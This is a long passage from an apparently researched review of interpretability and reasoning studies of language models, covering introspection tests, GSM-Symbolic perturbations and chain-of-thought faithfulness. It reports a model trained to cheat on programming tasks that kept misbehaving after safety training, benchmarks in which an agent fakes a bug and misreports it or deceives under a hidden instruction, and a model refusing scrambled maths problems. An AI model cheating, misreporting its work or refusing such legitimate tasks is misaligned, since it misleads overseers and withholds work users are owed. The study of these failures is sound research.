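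The model usually didn't write this objection in its response. In 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11 per cent it stopped writing. When the forced answer was a factual error or another person's misstated preference, the model argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped. So "BUT" is more than an early sign of a correction that the model is about to write. It could still be a trace of the sort of answer Claude would normally give, which conflicts with the forced answer. That would be a real internal conflict, but it wouldn't require the model to represent the preference as its own.

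The third sign is the most striking but also the least certain. When the researchers told the models not to think about something while copying a sentence, both models failed, but only the post-trained model regularly seemed to register the failure. A word beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93 per cent of trials in the post-trained model and 17 per cent in the base model. "Damn" did so on 82 and 30 per cent. None of these words appeared when the models were told to think about the same thing.

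Gurnee and colleagues call their reading of this result speculative because they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction itself might cause them, since being told not to think of a bridge may bring failure to mind whether or not the model goes on to think of one. Comparing trials where suppression failed with trials where it worked would help test this, but that wasn't possible here because suppression almost never worked.

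### Following a bad habit through training

Comparing several checkpoints can separate the effects of human feedback from those of other training stages. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught to cheat. The model was trained first on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then with rewards on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat often, and finally for safety with human feedback. A fourth checkpoint, trained with neither the documents nor the rewards, served as a baseline.

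The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary programming requests, made its reply begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens. The baseline had almost none. Training on the documents alone produced many. Rewards for passing the programming tasks increased the count, and human feedback then reduced it, but not to the baseline level.

In this series, the model learned the concepts from text about cheating, rewards strengthened them, and human feedback only partly reversed the change. The model's behaviour changed in a similar way. After the safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on programming tasks, where the lens also showed the words. The words did not appear on other kinds of prompt at any checkpoint. It therefore seems more likely that the feedback didn't cover the situations where the model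 misbehaved than that it taught the model to hide a general intention.

### Training on a question that nobody asks

If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of words it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does without an interruption. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

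1. **Interrupt a task.** They took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random point.
2. **Ask it to reflect.** They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. **Write a good reflection.** The model wrote one with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in front of it. (The constitution is the document that describes how Claude should behave.) The researchers then deleted the principles from the example.
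4. **Train only on the reflection.** The loss covered the words of the reflection and nothing else, so the model never trained on a better way of doing the task.

They then tested it on two benchmarks without asking for any reflection. The first has 27 cases in which an agent looking for software bugs has failed to find one, faked one, and has to report on its progress. Another language model graded the reports from 0 (openly admits the fake) to 1 (presents it as real). In the second, a system prompt gives the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more business.

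The researchers also found words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active in the J-space after training, and removed their directions. These are the average scores, where lower is more honest.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Before, with directions removed | After, with directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
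| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first benchmark, removing the directions eliminated most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the new concepts caused the improvement, since general damage from the removal would have affected the original model too. The second result is weaker evidence, because removal made both models less honest and only reduced the trained model's lead from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must come from something the researchers didn't remove.

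Training on one piece of text can change behaviour in another because later words train earlier states here, just as they do in next-token prediction. If having "honest" active during the task makes the reflection easier to predict, training will favour activating it then. At test time, the model still has these earlier states when it continues its task without stopping to reflect.

The model learned by imitating examples, some of them about what it should have done. This was not preference training, since nobody compared two answers and no reward model scored them. Still, the result suggests how ordinary post-training might unintentionally change the computation a model does without writing it out. Training a model to explain its answers well could affect how it handles similar questions when it gives no explanation, if the concepts in the explanation also help produce the answer.

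### Is alignment superficial?

Zhou and colleagues, and later Lin and colleagues, are associated with the claim that alignment is superficial. On this view, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from next-token prediction, and post-training mainly teaches it a style and format for using them. If so, feedback can't be an important source of thought-like structure.

The most direct way to test the claim for feedback is to train copies of one model on preferences alone. Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with toxic language, and concluded that preference training had taught the model to bypass its toxic representations without removing them. Sinha and colleagues cite a similar result, in which DPO made toxic features harder to read from early layers and shifted them to later ones. A model that avoids saying something may therefore still have the representations it needs to say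 it. These results support the superficial view about what feedback removes, but leave open what it adds.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show how little we can infer from behaviour about a model's internal structure. They applied six preference methods to three models of 3 or 4 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, and used a probe to test how well each model's activity distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, PPO and SimPO made little difference, and DPO and ORPO made separation harder in two of the three models.

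These changes had little to do with how well the models answered. On a general test of conversation scored out of 10, DPO raised the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 6.45 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 7.39, although the probe did worse on both. The probe also did worse after ORPO, but this time the Llama model's score fell to 2.12. A probe for preferred answers evidently doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers, much less its reasoning.

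Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment Is Localized* that the changes from preference training are in a few middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured whether the base model then favoured the answers people had preferred. The effect was largest in the middle layers, and four directions in one layer's activations reproduced nearly all of it.

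I put little weight on this result because it comes from one pair of small models and 80 pairs of answers. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, since Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. A separate statistical analysis selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so a bigger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller effect. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that layer 8 encodes the preference.

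Much of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which could mean that the change is small, that it happens close to the output, or that it adds no new ability. A small change isn't necessarily trivial, as swapping a single word in the J-space shows. The Tylenol result is evidence against the idea that post-training acts only near the output, because the models differ in their middle layers while they are still processing the input. We can't tell from either result whether preference training can give a model a new ability.

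### Noticing a planted concept

The best evidence on that comes from a strange test. Researchers add a pattern of activity for some concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream, and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". The edit is

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the pattern for the concept and α is the strength. Nothing in the text mentions bread, so a model that answers correctly has to be using something about its internal state.

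Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in 2025 and reports it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Adding a pattern for bread makes a model likely to talk about bread, which doesn't show that the model noticed the pattern. So he counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought *before* it mentioned the concept. Some Claude models did this some of the time. He also tested base models, but couldn't tell whether the differences among post-trained models came from their first stage of training, their post-training or both.

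*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) answers much of that question with open models. It measures how often a model reports an injected thought when there is one and when there isn't. The second rate is needed because a model that always says yes would detect every injection. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time when there was one and 42 per cent when there wasn't, so its answers were no better than guessing. The post-trained version detected a moderate share of the injected thoughts and raised no false alarms.

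The OLMo checkpoints show that the change happened during DPO. After training on example answers, the model still had more false alarms than correct detections, but DPO nearly eliminated the false alarms while preserving some of the correct detections. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained copies of the example-answer checkpoint in different ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers.

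| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 |
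| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

This design is much better than comparing a base model with a finished product. The copies trained to imitate the preferred answers and the copies trained with DPO used the same preferred answers, but only DPO also pushed copies away from the rejected ones. The effect therefore seems to depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The subject of the answers matters much less, since the effect persisted when the researchers left out any one subject area and appeared to some extent after training on any one alone.

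Injecting a pattern may work partly by making the model more likely to say yes to anything, but a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation. The researchers tested this by subtracting one concept's pattern from another's and injecting the difference, then injecting its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could push the model towards yes. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both injections worked 23.3 per cent of the time.

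The researchers also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. One set of features normally promotes the answer "No". Features in earlier layers respond to various kinds of disturbance and switch off the ones that promote "No". The researchers report that the base model has no such circuit. This evidence suggests that preference training helped build a computation that connects the model's internal state to its report, rather than only making an existing answer more frequent. That doesn't contradict the reweighting formula, which gives the best distribution of answers but not the computation a network must use to produce it.

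Post-training also seems to hide much of this ability. In learning to refuse some requests, models may also learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from zero to 7.3 per cent. So a low score on this test can reflect what a model has learned to say about itself as much as what it can detect.

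The ability is still limited, and the best OLMo copy both noticed an injection and named the concept only 7 per cent of the time. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B judched correctly whether a concept had been injected 75.2 per cent of the time, but when the prompt included a document favourable to introspection, accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent and false alarms rose to 97 per cent. Injected patterns are also artificial and don't occur in ordinary use. Noticing one is very different from following one's own reasoning, though both would need some route from internal states to reports about them.

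### Do rewards for right answers create reasoning?

Feedback from people or a reward model depends on how good an answer looks, while rewards for checkable answers depend on whether the answer is right. Rewards for correctness should therefore be better at encouraging a model to actually work out its answers. Researchers disagree about whether these rewards create new reasoning or make existing reasoning more frequent.

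Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked for changes in how information moves through a network. They estimated how much each connection between parts of the model matters:

importance of a connection ≈ −(gradient of the loss where the signal arrives) · (signal sent)

A connection's strength here approximates how much the loss would change if the researchers cut that connection. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, using only mathematics problems that both models in a pair got right, with answers of similar length. In the early part of each answer to one standard set of problems, the average strength rose by 19 per cent in a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO and by 14 per cent in a Mistral model trained with PPO. It fell by 1 per cent in a Qwen model trained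 with DPO.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own scored answers makes its internal pathways stronger and more varied, and that DPO doesn't. But they tested only one DPO model, and it differed from the others in more than its training method. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, the DeepSeek figure fell slightly at the same point in the answer on a second set of problems. More active connections might mean richer reasoning, or equally might mean redundant routes to the same result.

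Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to say what the changes are *about*. They trained a small Qwen model, which could already follow instructions, on mathematics with rewards, and saved 13 checkpoints. Features that researchers find separately in each checkpoint are hard to match up, so they found one set of features for all the checkpoints together. They could then measure

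change in a feature = its average activity at the end − its average activity at the start

Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were more than four times as large in a late layer as in an early one. The features that grew responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the breaks between steps, while those that shrank responded to things like the objects and units in the problem.

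Most of the early improvement was in formatting. The model got much better at putting its final answer inside the required wrapper. The share of answers that were both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent, while the share with the correct number, wrapped or not, changed much less. The researchers then took the original model and, without further training, amplified the features that training had strengthened. This raised its share of correct, wrapped answers to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's share.

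This result is as close to a superficial change as any in this literature, but when they trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 40.8 per cent. They also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these made the model much worse at mathematics, but adding them to the original model produced only a small part of the gain from training. A fixed addition can make a model start a new paragraph, but working through a problem requires the right features at the right moments.

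To test whether the reasoning was new, Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that another small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model tried each problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It solved all 29 at least once and was right on an average of 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so training had mostly made good solutions more reliable. Du and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in 2025, while other groups have argued that rewards can teach correct reasoning, or that long enough training extends what a model can solve.

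Sixty-four attempts make for a generous test. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>64</sup>

A model that solves a problem only one time in twenty would still pass the test on that problem 96 per cent of the time. The test also checks only the final number, which a model can reach by faulty working, though faulty working is less likely to explain a success rate of nearly a quarter.

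On long problems, it becomes harder to distinguish training that creates reasoning from training that makes existing reasoning more frequent. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it will finish 37 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but 64 attempts before training would almost certainly all have failed, which would have suggested that it couldn't solve the problem.

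## Testing whether answers survive changes to familiar problems

Researchers can also learn something about how a model solves a problem by changing the problem. If a model has learned how to add up a restaurant bill, its accuracy shouldn't depend on whose bill it is or whether the soup costs £6 or £7. If the model instead matches the question to stored examples, its accuracy should depend on how common similar questions and answers are in its training data. This approach needs no access to the model's internal activity, so researchers can use it on the newest commercial models. Most of these tests let the model write out its working, so the scores reflect both the steps it takes internally and the steps it writes down.

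### One problem, three changes

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). Here is one of its questions, without a detail that the study added: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. There are three ways to change the question below.

1. **New names and numbers.** Mia picks 30 plums on Friday, 41 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. The steps are the same, and the answer is 30 + 41 + 60 = 131.
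2. **An irrelevant detail.** Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190.
3. **An extra step.** On Monday, Oliver picks half as many kiwis as on Saturday. That adds 29, which makes 219.

A model that had memorised "190" would fail as soon as the numbers changed. A model that had stored the template "Friday plus Saturday plus twice Friday" could handle new numbers, but would fail if the problem added Monday. Including an irrelevant detail tests for a different shortcut, which is to use every number in the problem. This usually works because school problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, but here it suggests subtracting the five small kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

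The extra step is the hardest change to interpret, because a solver with the right method also gets more chances to slip.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, and made further sets with extra clauses or irrelevant details. These are the percentages of questions that four of the models answered correctly.

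| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

They suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. The second column is poor evidence for that. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the smaller models still got most of the new versions right, which they couldn't have done by recalling answers.

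Even the smaller models' losses are open to question. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for the link between versions of the same question, and found a significant change in only eight. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 tests would produce about one such result by chance, so some of the eight effects are probably real. But the new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly.

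A retest on a later model found only a small drop in accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and altered questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it got 97.9 per cent of the originals and 96.6 per cent of the altered versions right. In 18 pairs it got only the original right, and in five it got only the altered version right. The altered questions had by then been public for more than a year, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

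Models already differed in how well they handled longer problems in 2024. In one test question, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and adding a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Gemma lost almost half its accuracy when questions gained two such clauses, while o1-preview did slightly better than on the shorter versions. A limit that applied to language models in general would have affected both.

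### When the right answer is an unusual one

The mimicry account also predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted this even for tasks such as counting, where how common the answer is shouldn't matter. They reasoned that training on next-token prediction would influence whatever else a model does, much as evolution left people with back pain and a love of fatty food.

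*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When the model counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, which is less common in ordinary text. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

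GPT-4 could have been counting despite these large effects. Suppose a rough count makes 29 three times as likely as 30, while what the model learned from text makes 30 nine times as likely as 29. By Bayes' rule, 30 is then three times as likely as 29 overall, so the model would answer "30" even though its count favored 29. An accurate count would outweigh what the model learned from text, so a strong influence from common text may mean that the model's counting is inaccurate rather than absent.

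If so, a model should depend less on plausibility when it has a better way to find the answer. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a study of sentence structure, offers partial support. It compared questions about plausible and implausible sentences at several levels of complexity. Without written reasoning, Claude scored 88.4 per cent for plausible sentences and 81.8 per cent for implausible ones on easy questions about the second-simplest level.

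Allowing Claude to reason in writing raised its accuracy on hard questions at the sixth level of complexity from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent for plausible sentences and from 15.6 to 60.8 per cent for implausible ones. But reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so it doesn't always reduce a model's dependence on what usually happens. Even with reasoning, Claude got about 40 per cent of the hard questions wrong.

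### A detail that looks relevant

In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding irrelevant details to problems lowered accuracy much more than changing names and numbers. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail generally didn't help. This suggests that the models could do the arithmetic but used the wrong facts.

Some of the added details are fairer tests than others. In one problem, Liam buys supplies that "now" cost $291, and the question adds that prices were 10 per cent cheaper last year. The model o1-preview subtracted 10 per cent and answered $261.90, which is plainly wrong. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably assume that the questioner mentioned it for a reason.

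Newer models still have trouble with distractions. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate economics problems that appear in no public source, then made a second version of each by adding a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, both with and without a request to explain. The added passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

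When asked to explain, the models usually gave an argument that led to their answer, with or without the distracting passage. But the share of arguments that matched the correct solution fell from 57.9 to 45.9 per cent when the passage was there, so the distraction had changed the method and not just the final calculation.

Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection", because models that reason in writing by default lost 11.4 percentage points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The conclusion depends on how we measure the loss. The reasoning models started at 66.5 per cent and the others at 44.3, so the reasoning models lost about 17 per cent of their correct answers and the others about 31 per cent. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so neither comparison is very precise.

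Irrelevant information doesn't always make models less accurate. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on four-step deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Several models, including the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5, still got every problem right with 128 extra rules. One reasoning model, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to 65 per cent accuracy with 64 extra rules.

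The kind of distraction probably explains much of the difference. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy fell and written reasoning grew longer as distracting material became more similar to the question. A model can easily ignore a rule about something unrelated, but it has to understand an economics passage written to look relevant before dismissing it. A model that used everything in the prompt would fail with both kinds of distraction. Many current models evidently do select what they need, but they select badly when irrelevant material resembles relevant material.

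### The same problem in scrambled text

Researchers can test whether a model depends on familiar wording by changing how a problem looks without changing its content. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing two problems together letter by letter. A computer program could reverse each change exactly, and the researchers told the model how to undo most of them.

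GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Among the open models, Nemotron-7B lost 53 per cent and Qwen3-30B lost 47 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack, so a score of zero does not always show that a model couldn't solve a problem.

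The open models' failures are also hard to attribute to weak mathematics. Splitting words into separate letters removes the tokens that the models normally process. Gemini solved 99 per cent of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, and 65 per cent when the same text ran up and down. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. The researchers also limited answers to about 32,000 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong, which penalises a model that uses many tokens on decoding.

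### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument in June 2025 centred on limits on length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.

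Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't by default. Each model had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle and up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general methods for solving such problems.

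A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the scoring did not distinguish reasoning errors from copying errors. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *T* tokens right is *p*<sup>*T*</sup>. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being perfect. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

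The same formula shows that a model's success rate can collapse suddenly even if its method stays the same. Suppose a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will solve the puzzle with five discs 73 per cent of the time, with seven discs 28 per cent, and with nine discs less than 1 per cent. For very large puzzles, the list of moves may also exceed the model's output limit. If each move takes seven tokens, 13 discs need about 57,000 tokens and 14 need about 115,000.

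The other objection is that some of the puzzles were impossible, and it is decisive for those cases. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong companion. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but they still marked models wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisited the Hanoi and river puzzles, agrees that the original experiments included unsolvable cases.

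These objections don't undermine the results on solvable puzzles that fit within the limit. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and the models of early 2025 became unreliable as solutions grew longer. The drop in effort before the models ran out of space also needs an explanation. The *Rethinking* paper suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish, which would be a sensible reason to stop.

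Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, and they take this as a sign of weakness in exact computation. That weakness is real, but the result counts against the general conclusion that the models failed because they lacked a method, since they were given one and still couldn't carry it out reliably.

### Outside the training data

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows how much a test differs from the model's training data. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch and testing them outside their training distribution. The models' written reasoning broke down when the task, length or format differed from what they had seen. This is good evidence that fluent steps can come from narrow patterns, but weaker evidence about large models, because training a small model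 on a few kinds of example does little to make it learn anything more general. The taxi models whose map of New York was false were trained on similarly limited data.

Also in 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported that large models often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model might explain that alternate lines of a verse should rhyme, then supply a line that doesn't. A student who can define a concept can usually apply it, and exams depend on this. But a model can learn a definition from text that states it, and applying the concept may require a quite different computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds numbers is a similar case. A good definition is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same representation to define and apply the concept, as the test of range requires.

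### Which training documents helped?

Another way to test for stored answers is to look for them in the training data. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly individual training documents had influenced a model's answers. For reasoning questions, documents that showed a procedure had more influence than documents that contained the answer.

If the model had been looking up answers, documents containing those answers should have influenced it most. A worked solution with different numbers is useful only to a model that can apply the method to new numbers. But the result doesn't show how general that method is. A model could learn "Friday plus Saturday plus twice Friday" from worked examples and still fail when the problem adds Monday. The influence of each document is also an estimate, and a search for the most influential documents could miss thousands that each contributed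 a little to a memorised answer.

The study therefore undermines the simplest version of the mimicry account, but not more sophisticated ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues allow that models may match "more abstract reasoning steps" rather than words. The more abstract the patterns are, the harder it is to distinguish matching them from having learned a procedure. A pattern with slots for any two numbers is a procedure for that kind of problem, so the disagreement becomes one about how many kinds of problem it covers.

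### Games with unknown rules

The most demanding tests use tasks that no stored example could solve directly. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, a model plays small interactive games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. At release, the Foundation reported a best score of 0.50 per cent among leading models. In September it reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the shared software that connects models to the games.

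Written questions provide similar evidence. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) collected 100 questions at a workshop and retested them four months later, in September 2026, on models released in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra got 91 right with a single attempt at each, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 85. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had got only 44 right with 20 attempts at each.

These scores make it very hard to argue that current models merely replay stored text, because a machine that did, like the one Block imagined, would have nothing to look up in a new game. Any argument that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks because they failed at them in 2024 or 2025 is also out of date.

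But researchers can't tell from a score how a model achieved it. Suppose a game requires the player to push a red block onto a blue square. One model might infer the rule after two moves and plan a route. Another might try moves more or less at random, keep a written record of what changed, and repeat whatever brought the block closer. Both could finish the game. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after March, which would make the test more familiar even if the models hadn't memorised the answers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to change the rules halfway through a game, limit the number of moves, or look for a representation of the rule inside the model and alter it.

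### Does failure show mimicry?

People fail on altered problems too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The familiar wording prompts the familiar answer before they check the premise. We wouldn't conclude from this that they don't know the story or can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect the results of a schoolchild who understood mathematics to vary so much when only the names in a problem change, but that is a prediction rather than a measurement.

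Models make a closely related mistake. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 original *GSM-Symbolic* questions in seven ways and tested four older models. The stronger models handled rewording well, and the models reliably declined questions that left out essential information. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, all four performed poorly and tended to calculate an answer anyway. They could do the arithmetic and sometimes recognise an unanswerable question, but they didn't consistently check whether the question made sense.

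Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The distinction is useful here as long as it isn't used to excuse every mistake, and it can be tested. If a model has a sound procedure but uses it unreliably, it should succeed on some attempts at the same question, and help with the difficult part should restore its accuracy.

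Claude Opus 4.7's results on the Leipzig questions fit the first prediction. It had 20 attempts at each question and was right in 294 of 2,000 attempts. It solved 44 questions at least once, and on those it succeeded about a third of the time. Someone who tested it once on each question would have seen about 15 right answers and badly underestimated how many it could solve. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, but a third is a high rate for luck unless the questions had few possible answers.

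A small Microsoft model, phi-2, fits the other prediction. Długosz and colleagues found that it did worse on the altered school problems when it calculated the answers itself, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. The model could apparently set up the altered problems as well as the originals but was bad at arithmetic with larger numbers. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B also did worse on the altered problems, and the researchers found no explanation for this except reliance on learned patterns.

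A model that answers unreliably can also seem inconsistent between versions of a question, so researchers need to know how often it contradicts itself when the question hasn't changed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether answers stay the same across logically equivalent versions, and compares this with how consistently a model answers when retested on the same version. Newer models weren't always more consistent. Qwen2.5-32B's answers varied less across versions than those of the later Qwen3.5-27B in every family of problems.

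Repeated errors are better evidence of a shortcut than intermittent ones. In Akimitsu's experiment, the misleading passage made reasoning models switch between answers, while models with no reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer each time. Even when an error repeats, the shortcut may affect only part of the process. A model that answers 185 to the kiwi question has correctly doubled 44 and added three numbers, but has wrongly subtracted some kiwis because of their size.

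## Testing whether written reasoning steps are the ones the model uses

Most of the models in these tests wrote out their working before they answered, but there are good reasons to doubt that this writing is a reliable record of how they got the answer. If it were, researchers could read it and would have much less need for probes and interventions. A base model learns from textbooks and worked solutions, in which people set out a tidy argument after they know where it leads, so prediction teaches the model what explanations look like. Feedback training can then reward explanations for looking good, since raters see only the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described adding two numbers by the school method of carrying, but it had used a quite different method.

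Written reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can be real computation, since a model can read its own results back and build on them. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical work showing that this lets transformers solve inherently serial problems that they can't solve in a single pass. They also point out that when a person writes out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next, but a model's written steps need not depend on each other in this way.

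### A correct explanation that does nothing

Suppose a test asks for 17 × 24, and someone has left "Answer key: 408" at the top of the page. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408" and answers 408.

The steps are *valid* because each is correct and together they lead to the answer. But the answer may not *depend* on them. A researcher could test this by changing 68 to 78 in the model's working and letting it finish. If the model still answers 408, its answer didn't depend on that step. *Disclosure* is whether the working mentions what influenced the answer. If changing the key to 418 makes the model answer 418, the key influenced the answer, and working that never mentions the key leaves out something important.

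So this trace could pass the validity test and fail the other two. If the model had written "The key says 408, so I'll go with that", it would have disclosed the key's influence without giving a valid derivation. Much of the argument about whether models "really" reason in writing comes from treating a result on one of these tests as a result on another.

### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured dependence for individual steps. Weiyan Shi, one of the co-authors, discusses the work in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The researchers made small random changes to the numbers in a step, cut off the trace just after it, and added "The final result is". They then measured the model's confidence in the answer it had originally reached. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the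 numbers in those steps altered too:

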